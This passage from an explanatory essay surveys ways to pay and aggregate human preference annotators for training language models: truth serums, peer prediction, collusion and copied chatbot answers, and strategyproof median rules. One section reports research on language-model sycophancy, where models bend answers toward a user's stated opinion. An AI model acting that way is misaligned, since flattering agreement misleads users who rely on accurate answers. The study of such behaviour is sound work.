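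To reduce the cost, a project could ask for predictions on a random tenth of the pairs, after the annotator has submitted the label, and pay ten times as much per point on those. Annotators couldn't tell in advance which labels would be scored, but their pay would depend more on luck.

### The surprisingly popular answer

A developer can also use predictions to choose between answers. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) propose selecting the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people chose another.

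The question in their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large, famous city. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg and expect many others to get it wrong. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if the right answer were no, and 90% would say yes if it were yes. People know these two figures but not which case is real, so their predictions of the share who say yes fall between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, lower than predicted, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

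Weighting votes by confidence can't reliably identify the right answer. Prelec and colleagues prove this with two questions that have different right answers but draw identical votes and confidence ratings from ideal reasoners. One asks whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
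| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share for yes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions distinguish the two questions, so a developer can't get the same information from the strength ratings that many preference interfaces already collect.

Prelec and colleagues found that the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions, and 48% fewer on questions about state capitals. In another study, respondents judged the prices of artworks. Most people know that expensive works are rare, so a panel counts that fact once for each member and votes too low. For a $100,000 work, an average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, but the majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high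 price from 50% to about 25%.

On general-knowledge questions, the rule made just 14% fewer errors than majority voting. This was the only study that used Mechanical Turk workers, whose average predictions were between 40% and 60% on 81% of the questions, compared with 22% in the other studies. Prelec and colleagues note that people who find the prediction too hard are likely to answer fifty-fifty or guess. If everyone predicts fifty-fifty, the rule gives the same result as a majority vote. Preference annotators are more like crowd workers than like dermatologists or art professionals, so the 14% reduction may be the better guide to how well the rule would work when they label factual questions.

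The rule could do harm on the necklace pair. Suppose the 100 annotators predicted, on average, that 75 would choose the long answer, but only 66 did. The short answer would then be surprisingly popular, and the rule would select it even though two-thirds of people prefer the long one. It would be surprisingly popular only because people overestimated how many others share the majority's taste. In comments published by PsyPost, Seung called the method elitist in the sense that it tries to identify people with expert knowledge. Prelec and colleagues suggest using it for panel decisions about artistic merit, but this assumes that there is a best answer for the experts to know.

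A developer who wants to report how annotators' preferences are split should record 66% and 34%. Bayesian truth serum can still help, because its payments give annotators a reason to answer honestly and don't alter the recorded shares.

Annotators who want their answer to win could also predict that few others will choose it, so that it looks surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues recommend the truth serum's payments to discourage this, though annotators who coordinate their predictions are harder to deal with.

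### Estimating the predictions from the answers

When the respondents are language models, a developer can calculate the predictions instead of asking for them. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) do this in *Beyond Majority Voting* by measuring how often each pair of models agrees across many questions. They can then estimate how likely model 2 is to answer A when model 1 does.

The surprisingly popular rule does worse than majority voting here. In one example, two models are always right and two answer by coin flip. When both random models are wrong, the vote is tied at two each. Because the accurate models always agree with each other, the calculation predicts 2.33 votes for their answer. That answer gets only 2, so the rule picks the wrong one. Overall, the rule is right 75% of the time, compared with 87.5% for majority voting with random tie-breaking.

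Ai and colleagues think that language models have less of the shared bias that the rule corrects. How the researchers obtain the predictions may also matter. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can predict that many others will answer Philadelphia, but an agreement rate averaged over thousands of shuffled questions doesn't show which mistake is common on any one of them.

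They therefore reverse the rule by predicting votes as if each model had given the opposite answer, which lowers the expected vote for answers backed by models that usually agree. In the example, the right answer now has 1.67 predicted votes and wins. With four strong models on UltraFeedback's preference labels, this inverse rule was right on 73.26% of pairs, compared with 72.21% for majority voting. Using the inverse rule to estimate each model's accuracy and then weighting votes by log-odds reached 73.66%. The best single model scored 73.14%, only slightly below the inverse rule, but a developer without known answers couldn't tell which model was best.

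The inverse rule would be dangerous with colluding annotators. If the two accurate models were replaced by two people who always gave the same random answer, every agreement rate in the example would stay the same, and the rule would favor their answers.

### Using the truth serum to train a language model

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses the truth serum as a training reward to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what the user seems to believe. Human preference labels can encourage sycophancy, since people often prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. The experiment treats 64 answers sampled from one model as the respondents, so its results are not evidence about using the truth serum to pay people.

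Each training prompt contains a true-or-false question, a user's opinion about the answer and a role, such as school teacher. Each of the 64 sampled responses gives an answer and predicts what percentage of people would say "true". The truth serum scores the responses against one another, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called GRPO makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The training uses no correct answers or preference labels.

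An answer that only repeats the user's opinion adds no information about what the model believes. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in a large group such an answer earns less on average than an honest one, once the predictions account for how many responses will follow the user. Until then, responses that side with the user are more common than predicted, so they earn a reward. In four of the five runs that used some form of the score, sycophancy did rise early in training before it fell.

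In the main test, SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, answered 100 new questions with and without the user's opinion. The share of answers that flipped fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the opinion rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by two percentage points. The table compares these results with those from other rewards, in percentage points.

| Reward | Change in flip rate | Change in accuracy under pressure |
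|---|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Correctness, using known answers | −18 | +17 |
| Peer truth serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust truth serum | +11 | −13 |
| Robust truth serum with fixed total pay | 0 | −5 |

With the information score alone, nothing kept the predictions accurate, and the model ended up giving nearly the same answer to every question. The success of the prediction score alone is harder to explain, because that score doesn't depend on the answer. The model was told in its prompt that surprisingly common answers would earn a reward, which may have had an effect by itself. Responses that matched the majority answer may also have contained better predictions.

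The robust version has the stronger guarantee for small groups, yet it failed. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the extra reward for rare answers reduces sycophancy, since both successful serums have it and the robust versions don't. They also note that the robust score depends on only two other responses instead of all 64, which makes it much noisier and could explain the failure more simply. With one run per reward, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

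Results for other models were weaker. On the same true-or-false questions, the flip rate rose by one to three points for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of similar size. It fell by nine points for Phi-3, but only after the researchers used the correct answers to choose which version of the trained model to keep. In longer conversations, where a user pushed back repeatedly, all five models held their positions longer on average, but the improvement was statistically significant for only three.

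Fine-tuning on synthetic examples with known answers reduced SmolLM3's flip rate to 1% with about an eightieth of the compute, so the truth serum makes sense here only when correct answers are scarce. The samples nearly meet the common-prior assumption because they come from the same parameters and prompt. But they also share the model's misconceptions, and Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that the reward would preserve a mistaken belief.

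## When peer-based payments reward collusion

A payment that compares Ada's labels with Ben's rewards her for honesty as long as Ben is honest too. If they agree to report something other than their honest judgments, or both use the same shortcut, it may reward them for that instead.

### Three guarantees

The weakest guarantee is that honesty is an equilibrium, so Ada can't gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The forecast payment of Miller and colleagues and the robust Bayesian truth serum both offer this, but other equilibria may pay more. Under the robust truth serum, three annotators can each earn the maximum of 2 points without reading anything if they all answer A and predict that 100% of people will answer A. Honest annotators in the earlier three-person example average about 1.6.

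A stronger guarantee is that no other equilibrium pays more than honesty. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule has this property for two labels, and correlated agreement has a slightly weaker version for any number of labels. In *Sequential Peer Prediction*, Liu and Chen (2017) chose the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule over plain output agreement because annotators who always give the same answer earn nothing under it. But in the earlier balanced batch, where annotators are right 80% of the time, they each earn 0.18 points whether they all report honestly or all reverse their labels.

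For items that differ in kind, *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) offers a version of correlated agreement under which annotators who deviate together gain almost nothing, but it needs many labels per item. Ignoring constants, keeping the possible gain below 0.1 across 10,000 pairs would take roughly 2,400 annotators per pair.

The strongest guarantee is that an annotator earns the most by labeling honestly, whatever the other annotators do. Kong published a determinant-based rule with this property in 2020. In its smallest version, Ada and Ben label four items, split into two blocks of two. A block scores 0 if either annotator gives both items the same label. Otherwise it scores 1 if their labels match and −1 if they are opposite. Each annotator's payment is the product of the two block scores.

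"Whatever the others do" covers only consistent strategies, which treat every item alike, such as reporting what you saw or flipping a coin. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) gives an example of an inconsistent strategy, in which Ben ignores the items and always reports safe, unsafe, safe, unsafe. Ada averages 0 if she is honest and earns 1 every time if she submits the same pattern. If both were honest and never wrong, they would average ¼, and at 80% accuracy they would average about 0.03.

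Frongillo also shows that as long as Ben treats every item alike, Ada can't gain by looking through the whole batch before she answers, so honesty remains an equilibrium. But recent theory still mostly leaves out agreed patterns. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) assumes that strategies are fixed across tasks, and so does *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026), which adds that its definition doesn't cover arbitrary joint strategies.

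So none of the three guarantees protects the developer from annotators who change their behaviour together. A group may gain by lying together even when no member can gain by lying alone, and the best-paid equilibrium is the best only among the strategies the model allows. Even if honesty were each annotator's best choice whatever the others did, they might all earn more if everyone lied, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

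Shuffling the items defeats patterns based on their order. Shnayder and colleagues introduced correlated agreement in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016), which relies on random order for this reason. If Ada and Ben each see the items in a different random order, their "safe, unsafe, safe, unsafe" answers no longer line up and earn nothing on average. But annotators can still coordinate based on what the items contain.

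### Cheap signals and copied answers

Annotators can coordinate by reporting something that takes little effort to judge and that they expect others to report too, such as which response is longer. If everyone marks the longer response as better, their labels always match on the same pair and match half the time on different pairs. Under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, each annotator then earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.50, nearly three times as much as for honest work.

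*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) gives an example in which students grade one another's essays. Students who judge an essay's quality are right 70% of the time, those who judge its writing style are right 90% of the time, and those who judge its length are always right. If each feature is good in half the essays, the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule pays 0.08 when everyone reports quality, 0.32 when everyone reports style and 0.50 when everyone reports length, so students earn the most when they all report the feature that is easiest to judge.

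Annotators can coordinate on a low-effort signal even if it is meaningless. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) point out in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that colluders could run each item's description through a formula that turns it into an apparently random label. The proofs that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium don't cover such collusion because they assume that each annotator has only one thing to report about an item.

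Annotators can also save effort by asking the same chatbot and copying its answers. If they all do this, they earn 0.50 however often the chatbot is wrong, provided it gives both answers equally often. A developer who judged the work by agreement would rate it highly. Liu and Chen adjust pay over time according to the accuracy it appears to produce. They infer that accuracy from how often two annotators match, much as Bonald and Combes do. This would correctly estimate the honest annotators in the example as 80% accurate, but it would estimate the copiers as 100% accurate.

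Good figures on how often annotators do this are hard to find. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues in which as many as 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarise texts. Annotators may be less tempted to use one for preference labels, because clicking A or B takes less work than writing a summary. But chatbots have improved a great deal since 2023, and a click leaves no text for an AI detector to examine.

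Under a truth serum, colluders can manipulate their predictions as well as their answers. Take the pair on which 30 of 100 annotators chose A after everyone had predicted 15%. Suppose ten of the 30 agree to predict 0.1% instead. The geometric mean of the predictions for A falls to 9.1%, and the information score for answering A rises from 0.69 to 1.19. If the weight α on the prediction score is 1, each of the ten gains 0.50 from the higher information score but loses 1.39 for a bad prediction. If α is 0.1, they lose only 0.14 and come out ahead. Any positive α makes honesty an equilibrium in Prelec's model, but when α is low, the penalty for this kind of collusion is small.

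### Discounting the AI's answer

Zhang and colleagues propose a payment scheme under which copying an AI earns nothing. The developer has its own AI label the items, groups them by the AI's label, and applies correlated agreement within each group. The bonus and the penalty then come from items that the AI labeled the same way. An annotator who copies that AI gives all of these items the same label, so the bonus and penalty cancel out.

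Suppose the developer's AI is right 70% of the time. Among the items it calls safe, two honest annotators' labels match 68% of the time when they label the same item and 53% of the time when they label different items, so they earn the difference, 0.15. The table compares this with the ordinary Dasgupta-Ghosh rule when everyone behaves the same way.

| What everyone does | Ordinary rule | Conditioned on the developer's AI |
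|---|---|---|
| Reads and answers honestly | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Always gives the same answer | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses every label | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Copies the developer's AI | 0.50 | 0 |
| Copies another AI, also right 70% of the time, with unrelated errors | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Picks the longer response, if length is unrelated to quality or to the AI's answer | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The developer therefore has to guess which AI the annotators are using. Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring everyone against several candidates and keeping each person's lowest score. Even the right model may not be enough, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If the annotators share one set of answers and the developer's AI matches it on only 90% of items, copying earns 0.18, again more than honest answers earn. A developer could also sort the pairs by length, but would have to think of each shortcut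 in advance, and each added shortcut divides the items into smaller groups.

Zhang and colleagues prove that honest answers earn annotators at least as much, to within a small error, as any way of combining their own opinion with an AI's. The proof assumes that the developer's AI accounts for nearly everything the copied answers reveal about the truth and about one another. They also prove a narrower result for annotators who either answer honestly or don't try, for example by copying the AI or answering at random. This result assumes only that, among items to which the developer's AI gives the same answer, two honest labels are more closely related than two copied labels or a copied label and an honest one.

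They checked these conditions with five language models, the strongest of which was GPT-4, on the preference dataset MultiPref and on 3,459 social media comments that Mechanical Turk workers had rated for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. Separate answers from the same model were still related after conditioning, so the broad guarantee doesn't apply. The narrower condition generally held when the developer and the copiers used the same model. On MultiPref, GPT-4's labels were more closely related to people's labels than two experts' labels were to each other, but conditioning on a separate GPT-4 answer reversed this.

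The team then replaced some of the real annotators with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% mostly gave the most common label. On the preference data, a real annotator outscored a cheat 85% of the time under the conditioned method, compared with 70% under ordinary correlated agreement and 68% when Dawid-Skene supplied the scores. In unfavourable mixtures of cheats (the tenth percentile), the rate was 77% under the conditioned method but 43% and 41% under the other two, worse than chance. On the comments, the conditioned method beat correlated agreement by only one or two percentage points.

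These tests counted all the original annotators as honest, though some may already have been cheating, and nobody's pay depended on the scores. Dawid-Skene often does better when the cheaters don't use AI, and it works well when there are few copiers or each copier uses a different model.

Honest annotators earn less when the developer's AI is more accurate, because they have less to add. If the AI is right 95% of the time, they earn only 0.03 points per item. When reading an item takes 10 cents' worth of effort, the developer then has to pay at least $2.92 per point, up from 66 cents when the AI is right 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if AI becomes much more accurate than people, whatever people still agree on after conditioning may be their shared mistakes.

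### Can peer prediction make checking less effective?

Gao and colleagues prove that low-effort signals are a problem for every payment that relies only on annotators' reports and doesn't require the developer to know in advance how those reports are distributed. Suppose such a payment can elicit either of two signals, and the first pays at least as well as the second. The first could be the shortcut and the second the careful judgement, or the reverse, and the payments would be the same because they depend only on the reports. If careful judgement also takes effort, annotators can prefer the shortcut even when both signals pay the same.

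A developer can avoid this by having an expert check some of the items. For the unchecked items, the developer could pay a fixed amount or use peer prediction. Gao and colleagues prove that peer prediction doesn't require fewer checks than a fixed payment would.

Suppose a point is worth $1, reading an item takes 10 cents' worth of effort, and the expert is always right. The developer scores checked items with the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule but compares the annotator with the expert instead of a peer, so honest work earns an average of 30 cents per checked item and a shortcut unrelated to the right answer earns nothing. If unchecked items earn a fixed payment, checking a third of all items makes reading worthwhile, whatever the other annotators do.

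Peer prediction reduces the checks needed only if the crowd doesn't coordinate. When it is used on the unchecked items, a crowd that uses the shortcut earns 50 cents for each one. The developer then has to check 68% of items before everyone is better off being honest, and 75% before a lone annotator would abandon the shortcut while the others kept using it. If the developer could count on everyone else to be honest, no checks would be necessary, because honest work would earn 18 cents for 10 cents of effort.

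The theorem applies whenever the shortcut would be an equilibrium and would pay everyone more than honesty if evaluation took no effort and there were no checks. Gao and colleagues show that this condition holds for output agreement, the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule and correlated agreement, given a low-effort signal whose values are equally common. It also holds for the robust truth serum if its scoring rule treats both answers alike.

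Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, object that Gao and colleagues fix the size of the payments and count only the checks, although a developer can pay more and check less. That criticism of the measure is fair, but peer prediction still does worse in this example. At $2 per point, checking alone requires checks on 17% of items, while combining it with peer prediction still requires 60%. Xu and colleagues also object that Gao and colleagues add up the pay for separate items, although ranking annotators in a tournament often motivates them for less money.

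Their last objection is to the assumption by Gao and colleagues that people who make no effort all see exactly the same easily observed signal. Xu and colleagues simulated 50 annotators whose careless answers were random and unrelated to one another. When everyone made 60% of the maximum effort, correlated agreement motivated them nearly as well as checking half the answers, and output agreement did better than checking 60%. Kong's determinant rule performed poorly because its scores were noisy. Peer prediction was much less useful when everyone made little effort, since comparing Ada with careless annotators reveals little about her.

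The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a shared shortcut exists, and for preference labels it surely does. Xu and colleagues themselves say that the problem of easy-to-judge signals is potentially a very strong critique, and note that it is much easier to judge whether a chatbot's answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true. Paying annotators to agree on how authoritative an answer sounds could encourage models to make things up.

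Kong and Schoenebeck try to make use of the shortcut. They assume that people who know more can predict what people who know less will answer. Asked which US state is closest to Africa, most people guess Florida, but those who know it is Maine also know that most people will say Florida. The mechanism pays annotators for their own answers and for predicting those of less informed annotators, and it pays more for information that is harder to get. A preference annotator might say which response is better and which one a hurried reader would choose. One version requires the developer to know beforehand which signals take little effort to get, while another estimates this from the reports but needs many items per annotator.

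### Payments that tolerate saboteurs

An adversarial annotator may not care about pay but can still undermine the incentives of annotators who do. Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021), in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, design payments for crowds in which some annotators collude to do damage and the rest want money. Their simple rule compares Ada with one random colleague and pays her for the mutual information between their labels, which is 0.18 in the standard example. Adversaries can weaken the rule's guarantee by about four times their share of the crowd. If they make up 1%, honest labeling earns Ada within about 0.04 points of the most she could get, given enough items. At 4.5%, the guarantee is useless because the margin grows to about 0.18, as large as the honest score itself.

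The robust rule compares Ada with each colleague on a separate set of items. Each saboteur can then corrupt only one set, which makes the damage easier for a learning algorithm to detect. The margin shrinks towards zero as the sets grow. But the algorithm's theorem allows at most one saboteur per 900 annotators. MultiPref has 227 annotators, so even one would be too many. The rule might work with more saboteurs in practice, and a better algorithm would raise the limit. The rule's guarantee also assumes that everyone who wants money follows the same strategy on every item, so it doesn't cover a ring that colludes for profit.

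*Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) proves a much higher limit for people who submit trained classifiers instead of labels. Under correlated agreement, honesty remains the best choice as long as less than half the crowd is adversarial and the others are honest and as accurate as possible. If we apply the paper's condition to annotators who are right 80% of the time, the limit is 37.5% when the saboteurs know every answer and reverse it. Honesty therefore pays for Ada when the others who want money are honest, but the result doesn't rule out that they could all earn more by colluding.

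### When collusion stops paying

Whether copying pays depends on how many others do it. Let c be the share of Ada's possible partners who copy the same AI. Honesty earns more than copying by

(1 − c) × (h − x) − c × (s − x)

where h is the score for comparing two honest annotators, s is the score for comparing two copiers and x is the score for comparing one of each. Under the ordinary Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, with an AI that is right 70% of the time, h is 0.18, s is 0.50 and x is 0.12. If nobody else copies, honesty leads by 0.06 points, so the developer has to pay $1.67 per point to make reading worthwhile, compared with 56 cents if copying weren't possible. If 10% copy, the price is about $6.20. Above 14%, copying earns more even before counting the effort it saves, so a higher rate of pay only makes things worse.

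Conditioning on the right AI reduces s and x to zero. Even if 40% of annotators copied, $1.10 per point would then be enough.

A private agreement is easier to defeat, as long as annotators can't tell whose labels the developer will compare with theirs. Suppose ten of 200 annotators use a secret formula that is unrelated to the right answers. If the developer picks partners at random, each of the ten is paired with another only 4.5% of the time and earns about 0.02 points per item, while honest annotators earn about 0.17. The formula would pay better than honesty only if more than 26% of possible partners used it. But if the ten could recognise the items on which they will be compared with one another, they could use the formula on those items, earn 0.50 for each, and work honestly on the rest. They could do the same if they were able to choose their own items or partners. Fake accounts also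 help them by raising the share of possible partners who use the formula.

Random partners don't help against a shortcut that everyone can see, because every partner may be using it. The developer has to condition on that shortcut or make expert checks frequent enough that honest work pays better. Dong, Li and Wang (2021), in *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd*, train a reinforcement-learning system to set each worker's pay and decide when to buy an expert check. During training, the system prioritizes sudden changes in workers' estimated accuracy, which may indicate collusion. Annotators who took up the same chatbot one by one might not cause such a change. Dong and colleagues point out that if the whole crowd colludes, the developer can't reliably detect it without some correct answers from outside the crowd.

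## Aggregation rules for annotators who want to steer the model

An annotator who cares how the trained model behaves may give up a bonus to change that behavior, so the developer needs an aggregation rule that leaves annotators little to gain from lying. A rule is strategyproof if no single annotator can get an outcome they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report.

### Mean against median

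Suppose five people each say what percentage of a chatbot's medical answers should include advice to see a doctor. They want 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 percent, and each likes the result less the further it is from their own figure.

| Reports | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 (all honest) | 40 | 40 |
| 20, 30, 40, 50, 100 | 48 | 40 |
| 20, 30, 40, 100, 100 | 58 | 40 |
| 20, 30, 40, 50, and five accounts reporting 60 | 49 | 60 |

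When reports are averaged, the person who wants 60 gains by reporting 100. The others also have reason to exaggerate, and if all five do so as far as it helps them, three report 0 and two report 100. The mean happens to stay at 40, but every report is now 0 or 100, though nobody wanted either.

This exaggeration does not change the median. Someone who wants more than 40 can't raise it by reporting a higher figure, and can only lower it by reporting less than 40. Groups can't gain either, because raising the median requires a higher report from someone who wants 40 or less, and that person would be worse off. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) attributes this group result to Moulin in 1980. The result requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that each person has one favourite level and likes others less the further they are from it on either side. *Preference Restrictions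 in Computational Social Choice* (2022) points out that any other fixed rank, such as the lowest report, is also strategyproof under this condition. But the median does not protect against one person with four extra accounts, as the table's last row shows.

### Exaggerating with A-or-B labels

An annotator who only picks A or B can still exaggerate across many pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who finds A better by 1 point picks it 73% of the time. If they pick A on every similar pair, the fitted reward gap will be much larger than 1 point.

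Annotators can also lie about responses they don't care about. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cy each compare all six pairs of four responses. Ada and Ben rank them X, Y, Z, W, while Cy ranks them Y, X, Z, W. X wins eight comparisons and Y wins seven. If Cy falsely says that Z and W both beat X, then X wins only six and Y comes first, although two of the three annotators still prefer X to Y.

When every pair of responses gets the same number of labels, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their number of wins, as the Borda count voting rule does. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites work by Siththaranjan and colleagues showing that this gives annotators reasons to misreport their preferences. The paper suggests rules that are harder to manipulate, such as choosing the response that wins a majority against every other response. That rule would still choose X here, but sometimes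 no response beats all the others. The developer then needs a fallback rule, which annotators may be able to manipulate.

### How one annotator can ruin an averaging method

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study annotators who want to influence the trained model itself. Each of k annotators labels a fixed set of n pairs. An annotator's reward for a response is a weighted sum of d known features:

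reward = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + … + w_d × feature d

Honest annotators label according to their true weights, through the Bradley-Terry model, while strategic ones can use any weights. Both judge the trained model by their true weights. The developer wants the model with the highest average reward across annotators.

One existing method estimates how much weight each annotator gives to each feature of a response, then maximises the average reward, with an allowance for uncertainty. Suppose Ada cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Response A scores ½ on both features, while response B scores ¾ on detail and 0 on warmth. Honest labels give A a total of 1 and B a total of ¾, so the method chooses A. If Ada pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, A's total falls to ½ and the method chooses B. Ada's true reward rises from ½ to ¾,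 and Ben's falls from ½ to 0. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off annotator.

The damage can be far greater when an annotator overstates a feature that nobody cares about. In a version of the paper's example with eleven annotators, ten put a weight of 0.1 on accuracy, one puts a weight of 1 on puns, and nobody cares about bullet points. The developer is choosing between two models:

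| | Accuracy | Puns | Bullet points | True total reward | Total after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.990 | 0 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.995 | 0.100 | 0.995 |

The pun lover labels as if only bullet points mattered, giving them a weight of 1. Model 2 now seems slightly better, so the developer chooses it and loses 90% of the true reward. If the score for puns were even smaller, the developer would lose nearly all of the true reward.

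This example depends on ten people with weak preferences. When two responses differ by 1 in accuracy, each of these people would pick the more accurate one only 52% of the time, so their combined weight only equals the liar's. Scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size would defeat this attack, but it wouldn't stop Ada's lie about warmth.

### The k-fold impossibility

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any fully strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of annotators, even with unlimited labels. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Under that theorem, if at least three outcomes can win and the voting rule doesn't use chance, the rule can be strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning it always follows the same voter.

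The proof turns any election into a reward-learning problem. Each candidate becomes a response with its own feature, so annotators can rank the responses in any order. An annotator's favourite is worth 1 to them, their second choice slightly less than 1, and everything else almost nothing. A strategyproof training method would also be a strategyproof rule for the election, so it would have to let one annotator dictate the outcome.

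Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite style but share the same second choice. If one annotator acts as dictator, that annotator's favourite wins with a total reward of about 1 across all ten, while the shared second choice would have nearly 10. Picking the dictator at random doesn't help, since every favourite has the same low total. A later theorem by Gibbard also allows rules that choose between two responses fixed in advance, but when there are enough responses, those two will rarely include the shared second choice.

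This is a worst case. If most annotators had the same favourite, a randomly chosen dictator would usually do well. But a developer who wants a better guarantee has to restrict which preferences and models are possible, or tolerate small gains from lying, and Kleine Buening and colleagues do both.

### The pessimistic median

Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, is named after maximum likelihood estimates, the weights that make an annotator's labels most probable. It has four steps:

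1. Estimate each annotator's weights from that annotator's labels alone.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. Take the median weight for each feature, and find every set of medians that the margins allow.
4. Choose the model with the highest reward under the least favourable of those medians.

Suppose three annotators give detail weights of 2, 1 and −1. The mean is 0.67 and the median is 1. If the third annotator claims −9 instead, the mean drops to −2 and an averaging method would avoid detail, but the median stays at 1. If the median were uncertain and could lie anywhere from −0.2 to 0.4, the median-based method would choose a neutral level of detail, because either more or less detail could lower the reward.

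The proof assumes that the developer can set the average level of each feature independently, so the achievable combinations form a box, or hyperrectangle. The best model then has every feature at one end of its range, and the sign of the feature's median weight determines which end. With exact weights and an odd number of annotators, the method is a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature. Exaggerating a weight doesn't change its sign, and reversing the sign can only hurt the annotator. The impossibility result doesn't apply because each feature offers only two options.

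Since the developer has to estimate the weights, a small incentive to lie remains. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gain from lying ≤ C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where C is a constant and κ is larger when the annotator's pairs cover the range of possible models poorly. Four times as many labels per annotator halve this bound. An annotator with a weak preference might still exaggerate it so that noise doesn't reverse its sign, but the paper proves that this doesn't weaken the guarantee on quality:

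loss of average reward ≤ C × √(d × log(k/δ) / k) + C × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here κ* measures coverage of only the best model. More annotators shrink the first term but enlarge the second. Ignoring constants, logarithms and coverage, the first term is about 0.22 with 200 annotators and ten features, and reducing the second to 0.1 would take 40 million labels from each annotator. The actual loss may be much smaller than this bound. The factor of k remains even when all annotators have identical tastes, although pooling their labels would reduce the error in that case.

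The first term is also a problem because it relies on the median approaching the mean as the number of annotators grows. The paper states that this happens for any distribution of weights without heavy tails, but it fails for skewed ones. If 60% of annotators have a weight of 1 and 40% have −3, the median is 1 and the mean is −0.6, however many people the developer recruits. Because the median doesn't reflect how strongly the minority objects, the method would push the feature up, although pushing it down would give a higher average reward.

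### What the assumptions exclude

Linear rewards require the developer to know the relevant features beforehand. If an annotator likes jokes in casual chat but hates them in medical answers, the developer needs a separate feature for each setting. A neural reward model learns its features from the labels, so a strategic annotator might distort the features as well as the weights. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues also assume linear rewards in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026). They note that their guarantees hold exactly if the developer freezes the model's internal representation and trains only a linear layer on top, and otherwise apply only to an approximation.

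The box assumption excludes trade-offs, such as a length limit that forces a choice between detail and warmth. Suppose the developer can maximise only one of these features and picks the one with the higher median weight.

| | Detail | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 | 3 |
| Ben | 5 | 0 |
| Cy | 1 | 1.5 |
| Median | 2 | 1.5 |

Detail wins, but Ada prefers warmth. If she understates her weight on detail as 1, the median for detail falls to 1 and warmth wins. Annotators can therefore manipulate a median of weights when features compete.

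The method also omits ordinary training's penalty for drifting from the starting model. That penalty would often keep a model from pushing every feature to its extreme.

### Groups that trade votes

The strategyproofness guarantee applies when one annotator deviates and everyone else's labels stay fixed, so it doesn't cover groups acting together. Moulin's result does cover groups, but only on a single scale. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* cites a proof by Sui and Boutilier that taking a separate median for each dimension is strategyproof for individuals but not for groups.

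Annotators can manipulate a median rule by trading votes. Suppose Ada's weights on detail and warmth are 3 and −1, Ben's are −1 and 3, and Cy's are −5 and −5. Each feature can range from −1 to 1. If all three report honestly, the median weight on each feature is −1, so the model minimises both features, and Ada and Ben each get a reward of −2. If Ada and Ben agree to report 3 for both features, the model maximises both, and each of them gets 2. Cy's reward falls from 10 to −10, and the total falls from 6 to −6.

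Neither Ada nor Ben could have gained alone, and each would do even better by breaking the promise while the other kept it. Strangers may therefore find such deals hard to sustain. A political organisation whose members trust one another could sustain one, and a person with several accounts can coordinate them without an agreement.

### Charging for influence

Another approach keeps the averaging rule and charges people for their effect on the result. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider a company that fine-tunes one language model for several groups, such as departments of a business. Each group submits its size and a reward model, and the company maximises the groups' total reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without charges, a group that sees at least some value in every response can usually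 gain by understating how much it values its least favourite response.
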